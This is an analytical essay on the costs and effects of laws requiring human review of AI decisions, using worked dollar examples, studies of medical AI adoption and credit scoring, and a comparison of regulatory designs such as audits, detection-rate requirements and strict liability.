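In the running example, each decision costs the organisation $82.50 if a professional makes it, $16 if an AI makes it without review, and $27 if a person reviews the AI's decision, including $20 for the review. The table shows which option is cheapest for the organisation once the law forbids unreviewed AI. Genuine review catches 60% of errors whatever it costs. The $2 click, in which a reviewer approves the output after a glance, catches 5%.

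| | What the organisation does | Cost to the organisation | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | AI without review | $16.00 | $61 |
| Mandate, review costs $20 | AI with review | $27.00 | $45 |
| Mandate, review costs $50 | AI with review | $57.00 | $75 |
| Mandate, review costs $80 | Professional decides | $82.50 | $150 |
| Mandate, a $2 click is enough | AI with a click | $17.25 | $60 |

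When review costs $20, the mandate leads the organisation to choose the option that is best for society. When review costs $80, reviewed AI would cost the organisation $87, so it keeps its professionals, and society bears a cost of $150 instead of the $61 it would bear with unreviewed AI.

The organisation goes back to professionals once review costs more than $75.50. Society gains from review only if it costs less than $36, so between those two prices the organisation pays for mandated reviews that cost more than the harm they prevent.

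If the organisation can comply with a click, it will, even when genuine review costs only $20, because clicking saves $9.75 per decision, or $975,000 a year over 100,000 decisions. Society then gains only $1 per decision from the mandate, even though a person has approved every output.

A useful review requirement can also become wasteful as AI improves. If the AI's error rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, each decision would cost society $16 without review and $27 with it, including $20 for the review itself. Lawmakers could let the requirement lapse for systems with a proven low error rate, but a bank could not prove that its system's error rate on loan refusals was low.

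### Assisting professionals and avoiding the rule

Oversight mandates encourage organisations to buy tools that assist professionals instead of tools that decide, because a professional who makes the decision doesn't need a separate reviewer. Suppose a $1 tool lets professionals finish in two-thirds of the time without changing how many mistakes they make. Each decision then costs the organisation $63.50, compared with $87 for AI with an $80 review. It costs society $131, which is less than the $150 without the tool but more than twice the $61 for unreviewed AI.

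Professionals may also influence the oversight rule. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) models doctors who earn a fee for each review. These doctors gain the value of the work AI saves them, minus the profit on the reviews it replaces. Suppose a radiologist makes a profit of $50 on each report, and AI measurements save $25 of work per scan. The radiologist gains $25 per scan while a person still has to write the report. If the AI can write the report alone, the radiologist loses the $50 profit and is $25 worse off per scan, even if the practice keeps the $25 saving.

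In this model, doctors support AI while it assists them and oppose it once it can replace enough of their paid work. If they can influence how widely insurers cover AI but not how much review is required, too few patients get it, and the shortfall grows as the AI improves. If they can influence both, more patients get AI, but insurers also pay for reviews that are not worth their cost. Fooken and colleagues therefore see a case for having an independent body set the review requirement. In their main example, patients are better off under this arrangement unless it makes adoption very low.

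The model fits what American radiology organisations told the FDA in 2020, when they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that reads scans without a physician's confirmation. Their stated reason was that performance can vary between hospitals. This may well be right, and Fooken and colleagues do not claim to know the organisations' motives. The incentive also depends on how doctors are paid. With a fixed payment per patient, an extra review takes the doctor's time and brings in no extra money, so the model predicts pressure for too little review.

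Developers can also design or label a product so that a rule does not apply to it. Amir and colleagues point out that bans on practising law without a licence could stop companies from offering legal advice unless a lawyer oversees it. Many companies call their product "legal information" instead, which changes neither the advice nor how often it is wrong. Avoiding a rule can improve a product, as when a developer explains the basis of each recommendation to keep medical software outside the FDA's device rules. Bauer notes that in Europe, adding a reviewer who cannot overturn the output would not take a system out of the high-risk class.

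### Compliance costs and uncertain rules

An oversight requirement gives organisations a reason to pay for AI that is easier to check. In Ahuja's trials, having models cite sources and state their confidence made them about 23% slower but roughly halved the need for human review. At $20 per review, that would save about $10 per decision. Organisations get this saving only if the law lets them skip reviewing outputs the model is confident about. If a person must review everything, sources can still make each review quicker, but confidence scores are much less useful.

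Some compliance costs, such as documentation and staff training, barely change with the number of decisions. If they come to $200,000 a year, a bank that makes 100,000 decisions a year would pay $2 for each, while a lender that makes 2,000 would pay $100. Reviewed AI would cost the small lender $127 per decision, so the lender would keep using its professionals. Reviewed AI would be cheaper only if the lender made more than about 3,600 decisions a year.

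Clear rules can increase adoption even if they are strict. Suppose an organisation thinks there is a 10% chance that a court will find its review inadequate and make it pay $600 per decision. This risk adds an expected $60 to the $27 cost of reviewed AI, so the professional is cheaper. A clear standard that removed the risk but added $5 per decision would make reviewed AI the cheaper option again.

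Organisations may also wait if they expect the rules to change. Suppose a firm makes 5,000 decisions a year and would save about $278,000 a year by switching to reviewed AI. Adapting its systems costs $600,000, and there is an even chance that a new rule next year will force it to repeat that work. Waiting a year avoids $300,000 in repeat costs on average, slightly more than the $278,000 in savings the firm gives up. A firm with 100,000 decisions and the same adaptation cost would give up $5.55 million by waiting, so uncertainty delays small firms more.

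The European Union gave firms a reason to wait when it postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. According to Ethisphere's dates, the postponement took effect six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start, so firms that had prepared on time spent money earlier than necessary. But because existing systems are exempt, a firm can also gain by adopting a system just before the new deadline and then putting off major improvements.

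An organisation that drops review may later have to bring it back. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, include this risk in a protocol for deciding which jobs to automate. The protocol, from the Santander AI Lab, scores each job from 0 to 1 on four risks: loss of expertise, loss of resilience, regulatory exposure and loss of trust. The regulatory score is:

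0.4 × consequences for customers + 0.4 × legal setting + 0.2 × cost of restoring review

The last term, the cost of restoring review, reaches its maximum of 1 at €500,000. For a British loan-approval job, the paper assumes this cost is €200,000, which scores 0.4. The other two terms score 1.00 and 0.913, so the total is about 0.85. This exceeds the protocol's limit of 0.70, so the AI may make the decisions only under human supervision.

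In this example, the score would still be about 0.77 without the cost of restoring review, and the result would be the same. The example also assumes that regulation requires human involvement, but British data-protection law does not generally require it before a loan decision is made.

A simpler approach is to multiply the cost of restoring review by the chance of having to do so. In the running example, an organisation with 100,000 decisions saves $1.1 million a year by skipping review. A 30% chance of paying $200,000 to restore it has an expected cost of $60,000, so it should not affect the decision much. The risk is far greater if the reviewers have left and replacements take a year to train, because the organisation may be unable to make lawful decisions in the meantime.

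The protocol is more useful for deciding when to reassess a job. A job with a regulatory score of 0.62 can pass today, but the protocol assumes the score rises by 0.05 a year as rules tighten. It would reach 0.77 after three years, so the organisation may automate the job now but must reassess it by then.

The protocol also issues a warning to an organisation when AI handles at least 80% of the working time in a process, unless regulation requires a person in the process. This exception is risky because it would turn off the warning even if the legally required reviewer only clicked "approve". Researchers at the lab chose the protocol's weights and limits by consensus and have not yet published results from a study testing those values against past decisions.

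### When volume outgrows the reviewers

A review can start out genuine and become nominal as the number of cases grows. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, sets out the limit as:

number of outputs × review time per output ≤ reviewers' available time

Suppose an office has ten reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Together they can review 48,000 outputs a year. If the office receives 40,000 a year and the number grows by 30% annually, it will exceed that capacity in about eight months. Hiring one more reviewer each year would postpone this by only five months. After five years, the office would receive about 148,500 outputs a year, and even 15 reviewers would have less than ten minutes for each.

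This may look like an improvement in the accounts. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, the cost of a review falls from $20 to less than $10. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that the quality of review falls too. When a promotion cut the hours they had for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Naito proves that if the work grows by a fixed percentage each year and reviewers' time grows by a fixed amount, the work will eventually require more time than reviewers have. At 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the work by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth of the work helps much more.

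The argument applies where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easy to produce, as in courts, patent offices and academic journals. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total. Trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. Naito accepts that a hospital with a fixed medical staff is different, because it controls its own caseload. A company that sells AI prescription renewals also controls its caseload, but it earns more as the caseload grows.

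Naito proposes capping the hours reviewers spend and discouraging people from submitting very many or very complex documents. An office would score each submission by features it can count, such as pages and patent claims, without judging the content. Anyone who exceeded the limits would have to spend their own time waiting for each extra submission, so wealthy applicants could not pay to get ahead.

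The proposal would turn rushed reviews into a visible queue, which managers are more likely to notice than careless approvals. But the delays could harm people with urgent cases, and the rules might not survive a legal challenge. In 2007 the US patent office adopted limits on the number of claims, then withdrew them two years later after applicants went to court. In Naito's simulations, the proposal delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone, but the inputs are assumptions.

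Naito is too quick to dismiss AI checkers on the ground that somebody must verify them too. An organisation can measure a checker's detection rate on a sample of known errors without repeating every check. If the checker proved reliable, reviewers could spend their limited time on the cases it flagged.

### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to estimate the causal effect of a human-review requirement on AI adoption in medicine, law or finance. The available evidence is about related questions.

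Rules that make doctors supervise nurses may be the nearest real-world comparison. According to studies cited by Fooken and colleagues, relaxing restrictions on nurse practitioners lowered prices and increased routine care, although another study found no evidence of a change in patient numbers. Researchers also found no evidence that deaths or complications increased after a supervision requirement for nurse anaesthetists was removed. These results make it plausible that a review requirement can restrict supply without making care safer. But nurses have their own training and licences, so the results may not carry over to AI.

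Autonomous AI systems can examine photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and American clinics can use them without a doctor's review. The FDA authorised the first such system in 2018. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes how diabetes guidelines and a national quality measure then came to support its use. In 2021 the service got its own billing code, 92229.

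Adoption has still been slow. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* applies the 5% figure to eye imaging of any kind. If that is right, the share screened by AI was even smaller. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of the first system accepts liability by contract and reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system.

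Price and practical difficulties may explain some of the slow adoption. KFF Health News reports that Medicare set its payment at $45.36 per screening in 2021, compared with a median of $127.81 negotiated by private insurers. If the equipment and software cost $20,000 a year, a clinic would need about 441 screenings a year to cover the cost at Medicare's rate, or 157 at the private rate. Integrating the system with the hospital's computers took about a year at Stanford.

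Insurance claims show that use of AI services in general has grown rapidly from a very low base. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* counted 4,135 Medicare claims in 2018 and 157,956 in 2023, with eye screening among the five most used types. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, found that uses among adults with private insurance rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. Over the whole period, only about one eligible patient in 1,900 received such a service.

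These figures can't show how much the billing codes increased adoption, because researchers identified AI services by their codes and could not count a service before it had one. A large clinical trial also appears to have raised the Medicare total in 2023. Paying for a tool can increase its use whether or not it helps. Fooken and colleagues note that use of older computer-aided mammography grew after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, although large studies found that it did not make diagnoses more accurate.

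The evidence is better on what happens after clinics adopt AI eye screening. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that found both increases. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* compared clinics at Johns Hopkins and found that annual testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at those that adopted the AI. If a review requirement kept such clinics from using AI, some patients would probably go untested, but neither study measured whether a requirement would have that effect on clinics.

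Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 American managers in a randomised experiment, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. Some read about existing or possible rules before saying how many business processes they would use AI for over the next year. The average was about 3.4. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* reports that all four kinds of information reduced the number, even a reminder of existing laws, and that the trade-off between ethical concern and adoption was sharper in smaller firms. In an earlier version, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, industry-specific rules had a smaller effect than general ones.

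This estimate is causal, but it measures what managers said they intended to do, and none of the information was specifically about human review. The survey also dates from 2019 or earlier, when AI could do much less, so managers today might be less willing to give up a tool that has become more valuable.

In another experiment, reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who knew that a human-resources specialist would see how much they relied on AI followed its advice 14% less often than the 30.5% rate in the control group. Their accuracy also fell. A rule that requires detailed records of how reviewers use AI could have a similar side effect if reviewers reject good advice to look independent.

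Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI adoption in 24 industries across 15 European countries between 2021 and 2025. Heavier regulation of digital markets was associated with lower adoption. Concerns about legal uncertainty, ethics and privacy became less important, while problems such as a lack of data or expertise became more important. These are correlations, and the regulation studied was not about human review.

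The evidence from credit scoring is mostly legal. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that, two years after the SCHUFA ruling, German courts still disagreed about when a score influences a lender enough to count as an automated decision. SCHUFA has since changed its scoring method, and PwC Legal advises lenders that rely on such scores to provide genuine human intervention. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), reports that Germany's first comprehensive law on scoring was due to take effect in November 2026.

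Enforcement has also increased. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that Austria banned one agency's scoring practice but let an energy supplier use automated decisions for its contracts. Hamburg's regulator fined a company for failing to explain automated rejections. None of this shows whether lenders now automate fewer decisions or whether applicants get better decisions.

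Without Utah's waiver, Doctronic could not have let its AI authorise prescription renewals. But one state's experience cannot show how many companies elsewhere would do the same if their states stopped requiring a doctor to authorise renewals. Governments could find out by introducing or removing a review requirement region by region, in random order, and comparing adoption and errors.

### Comparing the designs

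Lawmakers have alternatives to requiring review of every case. The table applies several possible requirements to the running example. The assumptions are that the organisation complies as cheaply as it can, and that it has useful confidence scores or a working AI checker only in rows that mention them.

| Rule | Cost to society, $20 review | Cost to society, $80 review |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $61.00 | $61.00 |
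| Genuine review of every case | $45.00 | $150.00 |
| Review of every case, $2 click accepted | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| Genuine review of the least confident fifth | $36.20 | $48.20 |
| Required 60% detection rate, met by a $1 AI check | $26.00 | $26.00 |
| Random 5% audits with large fines | $46.00 | $65.00 |
| Strict liability, every error compensated | $45.00 | $61.00 |
| Strict liability, a quarter of errors compensated | $61.00 | $61.00 |

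Risk-based review does well here because the confidence scores are informative. If they were uninformative and a review cost $80, the rule would cost society $69.80, more than having no rule. With informative scores and $20 reviews, the organisation would review the most doubtful cases anyway, so the rule mainly adds reviews of less doubtful cases, which benefit society but not the organisation. Regulators also have to stop organisations from labelling difficult cases as low-risk to avoid reviewing them.

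A required detection rate makes the $2 click illegal and lets the organisation choose the cheapest method that meets it. If a $1 AI check catches 60% of errors, a rule requiring a human reviewer adds cost without catching more. If no AI check meets the required rate and human review costs $80, the organisation will go back to using professionals, as it would under a strict mandate.

Enforcing the rate requires tests and penalties. A reviewer who catches 5% of errors would almost certainly fail a test that requires them to catch 60% of planted errors. The fine for failing would have to exceed the $975,000 a year the organisation saves by clicking. If the regulator tested only one organisation in ten each year, the fine would have to exceed $9.75 million. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends also checking whether reviewers have enough time, evidence, authority and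 protection within the organisation to judge independently. This is a sensible addition because a reviewer may do well in a test but be afraid to reject outputs at work.

Audits leave the organisation free to decide how to prevent errors, but they need large fines to be effective. In the earlier audit example, checking 5% of decisions finds only 3% of errors. The organisation ignores $2,250 of the harm from each error, so making it account for the full harm would require a fine of $75,000 for each error found. Small firms could not pay many such fines.

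Regulators can use AI to choose which decisions to audit, but their staff may not be able to examine every case it flags. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds that false alarms then matter as much as the share of violations detected. Suppose an organisation makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 decisions. A regulator's AI flags 60% of the errors and 5% of the correct decisions, for a total of 6,100 cases, and the staff can examine 1,000 of them. They will find about 197 errors. If the AI flagged 90% of the errors, they would find about 269. If it still flagged 60% but raised half as many false alarms, they would find about 329.

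Strict liability makes an organisation pay for the harm its system causes even if it was not negligent. If every error led to full compensation, the organisation would review outputs only when the benefit to society exceeded the cost. It would not go back to using professionals just because review cost $80. But if only a quarter of errors led to compensation, it would pay an average of $750 per error, as in the original example, and would again skip review. Amir and colleagues also cite research suggesting that liability can discourage useful new technology when its risks are uncertain.

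Detection tests, audits and liability depend on somebody being able to recognise an error, so they work better for invented citations and many prescription mistakes than for loan refusals. For loan refusals, a regulator could penalise a bank for misreading an applicant's income or giving a false reason, and could require it to approve some applicants at random and report how many repaid.
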